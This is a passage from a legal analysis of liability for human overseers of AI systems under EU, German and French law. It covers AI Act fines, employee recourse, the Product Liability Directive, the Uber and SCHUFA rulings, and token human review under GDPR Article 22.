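Public agencies may face no fine at all, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far to fine its public bodies. Germany's implementing law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), rules such fines out. If the benefits agency were German, the regulator could fine neither the agency nor the officer for poor oversight, though it could fine a private software company that had breached its own duties. The regulator would have to report the agency's breach to its supervisory authority. One argument for the exemption is that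 a fine on a public body mostly moves public money around. But the exemption also removes one of the few financial incentives for an agency to reduce caseloads. The Dutch data protection authority's fine on the tax administration shows that a country can let a regulator fine public bodies.

### When the deployer is one person

A self-employed recruiter who uses an AI system to rank job applicants is both deployer and overseer. The Act's definition of a deployer includes natural persons, and the European Commission counts freelance work as professional activity. She has to assign oversight to someone competent, usually herself, and she pays any fine personally.

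Her maximum fine is much lower than a large company's because, for small and medium-sized enterprises, the Act applies whichever of the two limits is lower. If her turnover is €200,000, her maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €6,000. However, she has no employer to share a client's claim for damages, so insurance matters more to her than to the benefits officer.

### Deutsche Wohnen and the unidentified employee

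Under EU data protection law, regulators can fine a company without first finding a guilty employee, as the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). If they had to find one, the company would have a reason to help them do so.

Deutsche Wohnen, a property company, managed about 163,000 homes through its subsidiaries, and the group handled tenants' personal data, such as proof of identity and tax and health insurance details. When Berlin's data protection authority inspected the group's electronic archive in 2017, it could not establish whether the group needed to store the data there or had safeguards to ensure that it deleted data it no longer needed. In 2019 the authority decided that the company had intentionally failed, from May 2018 to March 2019, to take the measures needed for regular deletion. It fined the company €14,385,000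 and imposed 15 smaller fines over individual tenants. A Berlin court closed the case because, under German law, a company could be fined only if one of its representatives or senior managers had committed an offence.

The Court of Justice rejected that requirement. It held that a company answers for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, not just by its directors and managers. National law cannot make a fine depend on first attributing the infringement to an identified person, because that could weaken the fine's deterrent effect. But the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. It meets this condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if its management did not know about it.

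Employees' conduct still matters after the judgment. Heuking (2023), a German law firm, points out that the Court did not explain how to establish a company's negligence independently of what any individual did. Investigators will probably still read employees' emails and ask who knew what. The employees may be witnesses, and their employer could later use the same evidence against them.

In June 2026 a Berlin court upheld the fine against Deutsche Wohnen but cut it to €900,000. Lauwereys (2026) reports in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* that the court reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and worked to build a compliant system. Such reductions give companies some reason to repair their systems, which is more useful than finding someone to blame.

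The ruling does not automatically apply to the AI Act, which leaves member states more room to write their own rules on penalties. Germany has nevertheless taken the same approach. Under its implementing law, the old rule linking a company's fine to an offence by one of its representatives does not apply to the Act's main fines.

### Who compensates the claimant

The AI Act gives the claimant some rights against the agency but no right to compensation. Article 85 lets her complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets her ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision. National law determines who owes her the €900, apart from any claim against the software company.

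In Germany she would sue the public body, not the officer. Under Article 34 of the constitution and section 839 of the Civil Code, the state takes over liability when someone exercising public authority breaches an official duty. She does not have to identify who made the mistake, but she can lose her claim if she carelessly failed to appeal against the suspension. The state can recover the money from the officer only if the officer acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Leaving a letter unopened might be gross negligence if the officer had half an hour for the case, but hardly if the officer had 90 seconds. French law reaches a similar result by distinguishing faults in the public service, for which the administration pays, from personal faults that are separable from the job.

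For private employees, the two countries differ more. In Germany, if a warehouse overseer approves a robot's route without checking it and the robot damages a customer's van, the customer can sue the overseer for the whole loss. The overseer can then require her employer to cover the share that employment law does not make her bear, but this right is worth little if the employer is insolvent. However, German tort law does not generally make people pay for purely financial losses they carelessly cause. An employee of a private insurer who wrongly stopped a customer's payments would therefore seldom be personally liable to the customer, who would sue the insurer for breach of contract.

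In France the customer would normally have no claim against the warehouse overseer. In *Costedoat* (2000), a case about a helicopter pilot whose herbicide drifted onto a neighbour's land, the Court of Cassation held that an employee who stays within the limits of the task the employer assigned is not liable to third parties. The employer pays instead. The main exception is for employees who commit intentional crimes, even on the employer's orders.

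### What the employer can recover

An employer that has compensated a victim may want to recover some of the money from the employee, which is called recourse. German labour courts grade the employee's liability by how careless she was, while French courts hold her liable only if she intended to harm the employer.

| The employee's fault | What she owes a German employer | What she owes a French employer |
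|---|---|---|
| Slight negligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ordinary negligence | A share of the loss | Nothing |
| Gross negligence | Usually all of it, but courts can reduce the amount | Nothing |
| Intentional harm | All of it | All of it |

For ordinary negligence, German courts consider the employee's pay, the size of the loss, how risky the work was and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. An employer that gave its overseer 300 cases a day should therefore recover less than one that gave her 15. The employer also has to prove that the overseer was at fault, and it cannot use her contract to impose stricter liability.

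Even a grossly negligent employee is not always fully liable. In a case that the Federal Labour Court decided in 2010, a cleaner at a radiology practice tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner and pressed the button that shut down the magnet. The repair cost about €31,000. The court ordered her to pay €3,840, a year's pay in her part-time job. The AI Act treats a stop button as a safeguard, but this case shows that pressing one can cause expensive damage when the person doesn't know what it does.

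These rules make the fines in the effort model largely unrealistic. A German employer cannot charge an overseer for every error she lets through, and France's Labour Code bans employers from imposing financial penalties on staff. This protects overseers from paying for errors they could not have seen, but employers who want more careful checking will need to use something other than fines.

### Doctors and other professionals

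Professional rules can give an overseer duties that the AI Act does not. A German doctor has to treat patients according to generally accepted professional standards, whatever an AI system recommends. If she carelessly follows wrong advice and the patient is injured, the patient can sue her personally as well as the hospital that employs her. She still benefits from the rules on sharing losses between employer and employee, and the hospital's insurance will often pay, but she cannot avoid liability simply by arguing that the hospital chose the system.

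In French law, a doctor's liability depends more on her employment. A self-employed doctor is liable for her own faults and must carry insurance. Since 2004 the Court of Cassation has protected doctors employed by private clinics from patients' claims if the doctors stay within their assigned task, even though they make medical decisions independently. Patients of public hospitals generally claim against the hospital. In both countries, a professional body can also discipline a doctor even if somebody else compensates the patient.

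### Dismissal and prosecution

Discipline is the more realistic danger for the benefits officer. The AI Act does not prevent an agency from warning or dismissing an overseer, so employment law and her contract determine whether it can. In Germany, an employer usually has to give a warning before dismissing someone for careless work, and a court reviewing the dismissal can consider whether the employee could reasonably have done the job properly. Article 2(11) of the Act allows member states and collective agreements to give workers stronger protection where employers use AI. A trade union could, for example, negotiate a rule against disciplining officers for errors that their screens did not show.

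Carelessly causing someone to miss a benefit payment is not normally a crime in either country. If an error the overseer missed kills or injures someone, prosecutors can consider negligent homicide or bodily injury. German prosecutors can bring such charges only against individuals, though companies may face administrative fines. Prosecutors must prove that the overseer could have foreseen and avoided the harm, so an error she had no means of seeing should not lead to a conviction.

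French criminal law is more lenient towards people who contribute only indirectly to an accident, as an overseer who fails to stop a machine often would. She is guilty only if she deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger she could not have been unaware of. Ordinary negligence is enough to convict the company, so French prosecutors can pursue it even when the overseer's own fault was minor. In Germany, ordinary negligence can be enough to convict the overseer, and the limits on what she owes her employer do not apply to a criminal sentence.

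### A named overseer in German traffic law

Germany has already created a legal role for someone who oversees an autonomous machine. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas, provided that a natural person acts as "technical supervision". This person can work remotely and has four main duties:

- assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue on its own, and approve it only if the available data show that it is safe;
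- switch off the autonomous driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary;
- evaluate the vehicle's reports about its own condition and take any safety measures needed;
- contact the passengers, and take any safety measures needed, when the vehicle has put itself into a safe state, for example by stopping at the roadside.

The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself, so a few seconds of inattention should matter less than they did for the safety driver in Tempe.

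The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, is liable for accidents without proof of fault. For autonomous driving, this strict liability is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries from one accident. The Act presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but it does not extend this presumption to technical supervision. A victim who sues the supervisor must therefore prove that the supervisor was negligent. The keeper must also take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

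The keeper has to store data that can help establish what the overseer could have done, including when she approved manoeuvres, the commands sent to the vehicle, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. If the connection was too slow for her to intervene, the records should show it.

This arrangement protects the overseer much better than the AI Act does, because it gives her limited tasks, makes someone else pay first and requires insurance for her. It does not protect her from prosecution. It would be hard to copy in a benefits office. A vehicle can often signal that it needs help, but a wrong fraud flag looks just like a correct one, so the officer has to decide for herself which cases need her attention.

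### Who answers for automation bias

The missed letter may be an example of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the AI Act for mentioning this bias only among the provider's duties. They consider it plausible that Article 26(2) also obliges deployers to make overseers aware of it, as far as deployers control its causes, such as workload and training. No express wording in the Act supports this interpretation.

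They also argue that a provider must do more than display a warning. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, they think someone should assess whether the measures worked. On this reading, evidence of automation bias could count against the provider, and perhaps the deployer. Automation bias would not put the officer in breach of the Act, though her employer might still treat it as carelessness.

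Proving the bias would be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision rarely shows it, and that recreating the working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the information given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions. In some cases it is unclear whether there was an error for the overseer to miss. In their example, an AI system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 per cent, but the deployer may reasonably think that a one-person difference proves little.

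Putting the duty mainly on providers could also lead a provider worried about automation bias to design a system that encourages overseers to reject more outputs. The deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of wrong rejections. In the benefits office, officers might then clear more fraudulent claims.

### Does a written appointment protect the overseer?

An agency that follows Article 26(2) will probably keep a list of its overseers and their training. These records make the officer easier to identify when something goes wrong. If she has signed a statement that she understands automation bias and will review every flag, her employer can use it to argue that the unopened letter was gross negligence and not an ordinary lapse. The records would do little to show whether she had time to review every flag.

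More complete records can protect her, because most forms of personal liability depend on what she could reasonably have done. Logs might show that she had 300 flags that day, or that her screen did not display the bank data. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, among others, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe how they will organise oversight. If the agency planned for half an hour per case and gave her 90 seconds, the assessment is evidence in her favour.

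A written appointment can also help managers shift responsibility. In France, an employer can delegate some of its powers, and the criminal responsibility that goes with them, to an employee, but courts accept this only if the employee had the necessary competence, authority and means. German law can similarly extend some of a business owner's duties to someone expressly commissioned to perform them on their own responsibility, and the new AI law does not exclude that rule. A manager who runs a company's whole oversight programme might therefore face a personal fine, though it is unclear whether EU law would allow this. Neither rule seems likely to cover an officer who only reviews flags. But an employee whose appointment makes her "responsible for human oversight" has good reason to ask what powers and resources come with it. Baum and colleagues draw a similar moral distinction between an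 oversight role that a person actually performs and one that is only formally assigned.

The officer's main difficulty is that her employer controls the evidence. Deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, but many German damages claims can begin more than three years after the event. The logs also don't have to record that she asked for help. She would be wise to report missing time or data in writing when she notices it, and to keep a copy if confidentiality rules allow. Germany's parliament has extended the country's whistleblower protection law to breaches of the AI Act, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt. This could protect an officer who reports that her agency assigns untrained people to oversight, but a general complaint about workload might not qualify.

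On balance, an appointment that records only the overseer's name and training is more likely to expose her to blame than to protect her. One that also records her caseload, the data she can see and her power to stop a decision should usually help her, unless she had enough time to open the letter and did not.

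## Whether human oversight reduces the provider's liability

The benefits claimant could also try to recover her €900 from the software company. The company would probably reply that an officer reviewed its flag and should have caught the error. New EU rules on defective products give that reply little weight when an AI system physically injures someone, but they don't cover purely financial losses like hers.

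The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, as did the 1985 directive it replaces. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

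The new directive covers products that companies first put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, where it is less certain that software counts as a product. A substantial modification can bring an older AI system under the new rules, even if the modification comes from an update or the system's continued learning.

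Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany was among the most advanced of the twelve, and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) said on 1 December that the new law would apply to apps, software and AI systems from the 9th. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

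A directive does not by itself give a victim a claim against a private company, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline has to rely on existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### A patient at the back of the queue

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. If a patient's blood pressure is missing, the tool wrongly treats it as normal. A man arrives with internal bleeding, nobody enters his blood pressure, and the tool puts him near the bottom of the list. A nurse approves the ranking. The man waits three hours and suffers permanent kidney damage, which costs him €400,000 in care and lost income.

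If a court finds that the tool was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury, the manufacturer owes him the full €400,000. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce this, because the nurse is a third party, and under Article 13(1) a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. The 1985 directive already had a similar rule, so the main change for AI is that software now clearly falls under it.

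The manufacturer's other ways of avoiding liability are narrow. None of the defences in Article 11 applies merely because somebody was supposed to check the product's output. Article 15 prevents the manufacturer from limiting its liability to the patient by contract, so a licence that makes clinicians responsible for every decision does not affect the patient's claim. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would excuse some unforeseeable AI behaviour, but it is unlikely to excuse a mishandled blank field, which ordinary testing should reveal. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

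The manufacturer might also argue that a ranking is only information, which is not a product under the recitals. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, in the case of a reader who hurt her skin by following a newspaper's mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on it for hours. The triage tool seems different, because the recitals include AI systems in the software that can cause damage "through its execution", and the tool calculated the ranking for this patient. But the directive does not apply until next week, so no court has ruled on the point.

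In *Benavides*, the jury held Tesla responsible for only a third of the victims' losses. Under the European rule in Article 13(1), Tesla would have been liable to the victims for all of their losses if a defect in Autopilot contributed to the crash, because the driver was a third party. However, European courts would probably have valued those losses much lower.

### When the overseer is the victim

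Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if the victim's fault contributed to the damage. Suppose a man with diabetes has to approve each insulin dose that an app recommends. The app recommends ten times his usual dose, he approves it without reading, and his injuries cost him €100,000. A court that puts 30 per cent of the responsibility on him could award him €70,000. If the screen had shown a normal dose while the pump delivered ten times as much, he would not have been at fault and should receive the full €100,000.

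The same rule applies if the person at fault is someone the victim is responsible for. For example, a shopkeeper's employee carelessly approves a delivery robot's route, and the robot runs into the shopkeeper and breaks her leg. If national law makes her responsible for her employee's conduct, the court can reduce her compensation. The hospital patient isn't responsible for the nurse, so his compensation would fall only if he had contributed to the injury himself, perhaps by hiding his symptoms.

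A user who approves an AI agent's commands may be both overseer and victim. The directive covers the destruction of data unless the data is used for professional purposes. If a defective coding agent deletes a hobbyist's family photographs, he could therefore claim the cost of restoring them, though a court might reduce the amount because he approved the command. A professional programmer who lost a client's files in the same way would have no claim under the directive.

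### Does a human check make the tool safe enough?

Oversight can help the manufacturer earlier, when the court decides whether the product is defective. An AI tool that misranks a patient is not automatically defective, because every triage method makes some mistakes. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the safety rules that apply to it and the needs of its intended users.

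The manufacturer can therefore argue that it designed the tool for trained nurses and that the two are safe together. This is sometimes a good argument. A car isn't defective just because somebody has to steer it, and a triage tool that doesn't rank a patient until the nurse enters the patient's blood pressure may be safe.

But the safety of the combination depends on how well nurses actually check. Suppose the tool misranks 2 per cent of seriously ill patients. If nurses catch nine in ten of these errors, one seriously ill patient in 500 stays misranked. If they catch only one in ten, nine in 500 do. A manufacturer that assumed nurses would catch nine in ten, when one in ten was realistic, has sold a much more dangerous product than it thought.

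The recitals of the EU directive address part of this problem. They state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual telling nurses to verify every ranking would not be enough. They also treat some misuse as reasonably foreseeable, such as mistakes that a machine's user makes through "a lack of concentration". This seems to extend easily to a nurse approving her two-hundredth ranking of the shift. The evidence on automation bias and routine approval should then help the patient's claim, because it shows that manufacturers can foresee poor checking.

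This reasoning is in some tension with Article 13(2). If the overseer is the victim, his lapse of concentration may both help show that the product was defective and reduce his compensation. National courts will have to decide when an ordinary lapse counts as fault.

### How poor oversight design can count against the provider

The patient will probably find it hard to prove a defect in software he has never seen. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the tool was defective. If a defect is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the tool uses machine learning, he only has to show that one is likely. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict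 with the directive.

The patient could also rely on Article 10(2)(b), under which a court must presume a defect if he shows that the tool did not meet a mandatory product safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage he suffered. Article 14 of the AI Act looks like such a requirement, because it obliges the provider to design for effective oversight and names risks to health and safety. Suppose the nurse's screen showed the patient's rank but not that his blood pressure was missing. He could argue that the design did not enable her to interpret the output or notice the malfunction, as Article 14(4) requires. If the court agreed, the manufacturer would have to prove that the tool was not defective.

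He would still need to show that the defect caused his injury. Under Article 10(3), the court also presumes this connection if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. A faulty triage tool could be expected to cause harm by delaying treatment. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

Only the product's own failings trigger the presumption of defect. If the hospital put an untrained nurse in charge, it may have breached Article 26(2), but that breach has no bearing on whether the tool was defective. Courts also have yet to confirm that Article 14 counts as a product safety requirement. The recitals suggest that it should, since they give the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging function.

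The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 14 cannot trigger the presumption for about the first year. Until then, the patient would have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices if the tool is one.

An override button that nobody can use in practice therefore won't reduce what the provider owes the patient. Once the AI Act's duties apply, such a button could make it easier to prove the tool defective.

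### Whether the nurse would have made the same decision

Article 13(1) helps the patient only if the defect contributed to his injury. The manufacturer may argue that the nurse would have put him at the bottom of the list even without the tool. If that is right, the tool made no difference to his injury, and his claim would be against the hospital.

The record of her decision could matter a great deal. Suppose the hospital asks nurses to enter their own ranking before they see the tool's, like the radiologists who read a scan alone first. If she also ranked him as low priority, the manufacturer has a strong argument. If she marked him as urgent and changed her mind after seeing the tool's ranking, the patient has a strong argument instead. If she approved the tool's ranking in three seconds without assessing him, the tool effectively made the decision. Routine approval therefore makes it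 harder for the manufacturer to blame the human, at least on causation.

The manufacturer could also argue that her conduct was so extreme that it broke the link between the defect and the injury. This might work if she saw the patient collapse and left him in the queue. National courts decide when to accept such arguments, but if they accepted them for ordinary careless approval, Article 13(1) would protect almost nobody.

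### How the cost can return to the hospital

Article 13(1) governs what the patient receives and leaves national law to decide whether the manufacturer can recover some of the money from others. Suppose a national court attributes 40 per cent of the injury to the hospital because it gave the nurse too many patients. The manufacturer pays the patient the full €400,000 and, if national law allows, recovers €160,000 from the hospital. If the hospital can't pay, the manufacturer bears that loss. Limits on what employers can recover from staff should protect the nurse from having to reimburse most or all of the hospital's share.

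The supply contract may matter more than the court's percentages. Article 15 bans limits on liability only in relation to the injured person, so a manufacturer can ask the hospital to promise that a qualified nurse will review every ranking, and to reimburse any compensation that results from a missed error. National rules on unfair contract terms may restrict such a clause, but if it is valid, the hospital could end up paying the whole €400,000. Reed Smith advises companies to review their contracts' terms on indemnities and recourse before the directive applies, and a hospital that plans to give its nurses only a few seconds per patient has particular reason to do so.

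French public hospitals can owe patients compensation for injuries caused by defective equipment even when the hospital is not at fault. In a 2011 case about a heated mattress that burned a 13-year-old during surgery, the Court of Justice accepted this rule, provided that victims could still hold the producer liable. A hospital that has compensated a patient may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

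The directive treats a hospital as a manufacturer if the hospital retrains its tool so heavily that this counts as a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service. The same applies if the hospital develops a tool for its own use. In either case, the patient could claim from the hospital without proving that anyone there was careless.

### Losses outside the directive

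Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. The recitals state that purely economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The claimant's €900 is a purely economic loss, so the software company does not owe it to her under the directive, even if its bank matching was defective. The same applies to a job applicant whom a biased AI system wrongly rejects.

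Psychological harm may be an exception. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health, so someone who developed severe depression after her payments were wrongly suspended might have a claim. She would still have to persuade a court that the fraud-scoring tool was defective under the directive's standard, which concerns safety rather than accuracy in general. This would be difficult, and most people who wrongly lose a payment could not bring such a claim.

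These gaps cover many of the decisions for which the AI Act requires human oversight. National law may still give the claimant a remedy, but she will often have to prove that someone was at fault.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The *AI Liability Directive*, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim had shown that someone breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that influence. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

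| | Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | A defect, without fault | Fault |
| Who could pay | Manufacturers and some other suppliers | Anyone at fault, including deployers |
| Losses covered | Injury, property and non-professional data | Any loss that national law compensates |
| A human decides on the AI's advice | Still covered | No help with proof |

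The proposal in the last row would have excluded many cases of human oversight. Its Recital 15 says there is no need to cover damage from a human assessment when the AI system "only provided information or advice" that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that the victim can trace such damage to a human decision, so proving causation is no harder than in a case without AI.

That is reasonable if the benefits claimant sues the agency over the officer's decision. It is less convincing if she sues the software company, because an officer clicking "confirm" does not make the fault in the company's bank matching any easier for her to see. The recital would not have affected existing claims under national law, but by denying her the new help with proof, it would have made it easier to sue over the human decision than over the software behind it. This resembles a moral crumple zone,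 although the agency would usually pay instead of the officer.

It is also unclear whether an officer who confirms a flag without reading the file has made a "human assessment". If she has not, the claimant could have used the new rules, but only after showing that the officer hadn't read it.

Some politicians want to revive the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over it. A Green member of the European Parliament said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But an exploding charger is already a classic product liability case. New rules would add most in cases of wrongful refusal and discrimination, provided they did not copy recital 15.

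### Google's argument that users can check

German courts have begun to consider a related argument under national law. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop showing false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, had confused them with unrelated companies and linked them to scams. Google argued that users could check the summary by following the links, and knew not to trust AI blindly.

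The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. The summary made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources.

The court based its decision on sections 1004 and 823(1) of the German Civil Code, together with Articles 2(1) and 19(3) of the constitution, which protect a company's reputation. The decision was not based on product liability, and the court ordered Google to stop making the statements, not to pay damages. The decision is provisional, and So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal.

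On 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of what users understand. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it rejected trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results about imitation perfumes, partly because it thought users recognise such text as a summary of other people's websites. The two courts applied different laws, so the decisions don't directly conflict.

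Neither case involved an overseer. Someone searching the web has no duty to verify the information Google gives him, while a triage nurse may have been trained and paid to check. The Munich court's point about usefulness still applies to her in part. Hospitals buy triage tools largely to save nurses' time, and a manufacturer that advertises this saving will find it awkward to argue that the nurse should have reassessed every patient from scratch.

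## Token human involvement under data protection law

The benefits claimant cannot recover her €900 under product liability law because her loss is purely financial. Data protection law may help her in another way, whatever kind of loss she suffered. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that organisations leave entirely to software. Courts applying it have had to work out when a person really takes part in a decision and when their involvement is only token.

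Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as stopping a benefit payment does. The provision works as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on an exemption must provide safeguards, including a chance for the person to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

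An agency avoids these rules if the decision was not "solely" automated. If it employs one officer to confirm 300 flags a day, it can argue that a human took all 300 decisions. If that argument succeeds, the agency needs no exception and does not have to offer the safeguards. In the effort model, the employer wants the overseer to find errors, but under Article 22 the agency can benefit from her presence even if she never finds one.

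### What counts as meaningful involvement

The Article 29 Working Party, made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, warned in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018) that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Organisations that must assess a system's privacy risks in advance should also record how much a human is involved and at what stage.

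The guidelines are not binding, but courts have drawn on them. They are stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act in one respect, because they require the overseer to look at the data, while Article 14 requires only that a person *can* oversee the system.

They do not specify what evidence would settle the matter. The table below lists some facts a court could check in the benefits office.

| Requirement | Suggests real involvement | Suggests a token gesture |
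|---|---|---|
| Authority | Clearing a flag keeps the payment going | A manager must approve every clearance |
| Competence | The officer knows the benefit rules and the system's known faults | The agency taught her only how to use the screen |
| All relevant data | She can see the bank data, and logs show that she opens files | She sees only the score |
| Actual influence | The agency can produce cases in which a review changed the result | It cannot produce any |
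| Stage | She decides before the payment stops | The system stops the payment and she looks at it later |

Caseload is relevant to several of these points, and a court can work out the average time per decision by dividing the officer's hours by the number of decisions she made. A low override rate is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the system is accurate.

The interim suspension in the last row may itself be an automated decision, however good the later review was. If the system stops a payment on Monday and the officer restores it the following Monday, the claimant has gone a week without money because of software alone.

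### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber in April 2023. Four drivers had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. On paper, this process was more careful than the benefits office's, where one officer decides alone.

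The Amsterdam District Court, which heard the case first, found the human involvement sufficient. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*, the court accepted Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before closing an account.

According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023), Uber told the appeal court that staff in Kraków investigated every case by hand, but did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to remove the account permanently. It ruled for three of the drivers on this point. The other driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before deactivating the account, which made real human intervention plausible enough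 for the court.

It makes sense to check whether a driver was interviewed, because the driver may know something that the software doesn't. But an interview is also easy to hold just for show. Polish job counsellors interviewed every client and still changed only about one profile in 170. A company that reads the judgment cynically could schedule a five-minute call before each dismissal without changing how it decides.

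The court decided two linked cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against its competitor Ola, about drivers' access to information. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud probability scores among the processes the court treated as automated decisions. The finding of symbolic review concerned Uber's deactivations. According to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023), Uber was slow to comply with the order to explain them, and in October 2023 the District Court held that it owed €584,000 in penalties, which were accumulating at €4,000 a day.

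A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The French authority, CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" in certain deactivations, which were temporary for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent for low customer ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

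CNIL's list does not include permanent deactivations for fraud, in which Uber's risk team took part. The regulator therefore seems to have penalised the cases with no human involvement, which are the easiest to prove. If companies conclude that they can be fined hundreds of millions for having no reviewer, but that poor review is hard to prove, the fine will make token reviewers more attractive.

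### When the score is already the decision

The human who signs off the decision may also work for a different company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the contractual decisions.

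If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a credit agency which calculates such a score automatically is itself taking a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

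The Court considered three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, which the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was clearly true of the calculation. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and on this point the Court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court added that treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22.

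The bank employee's signature therefore did not exempt the score from the rule, and nobody had to establish how carefully she had read the file. But the result depends on how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a bank's staff regularly lent to people with poor scores, a score sent to that bank might not count as a decision.

Neither "almost all cases" nor a low override rate is enough to tell a careful officer from one who reads nothing, so a court would also need some of the other facts in the table.

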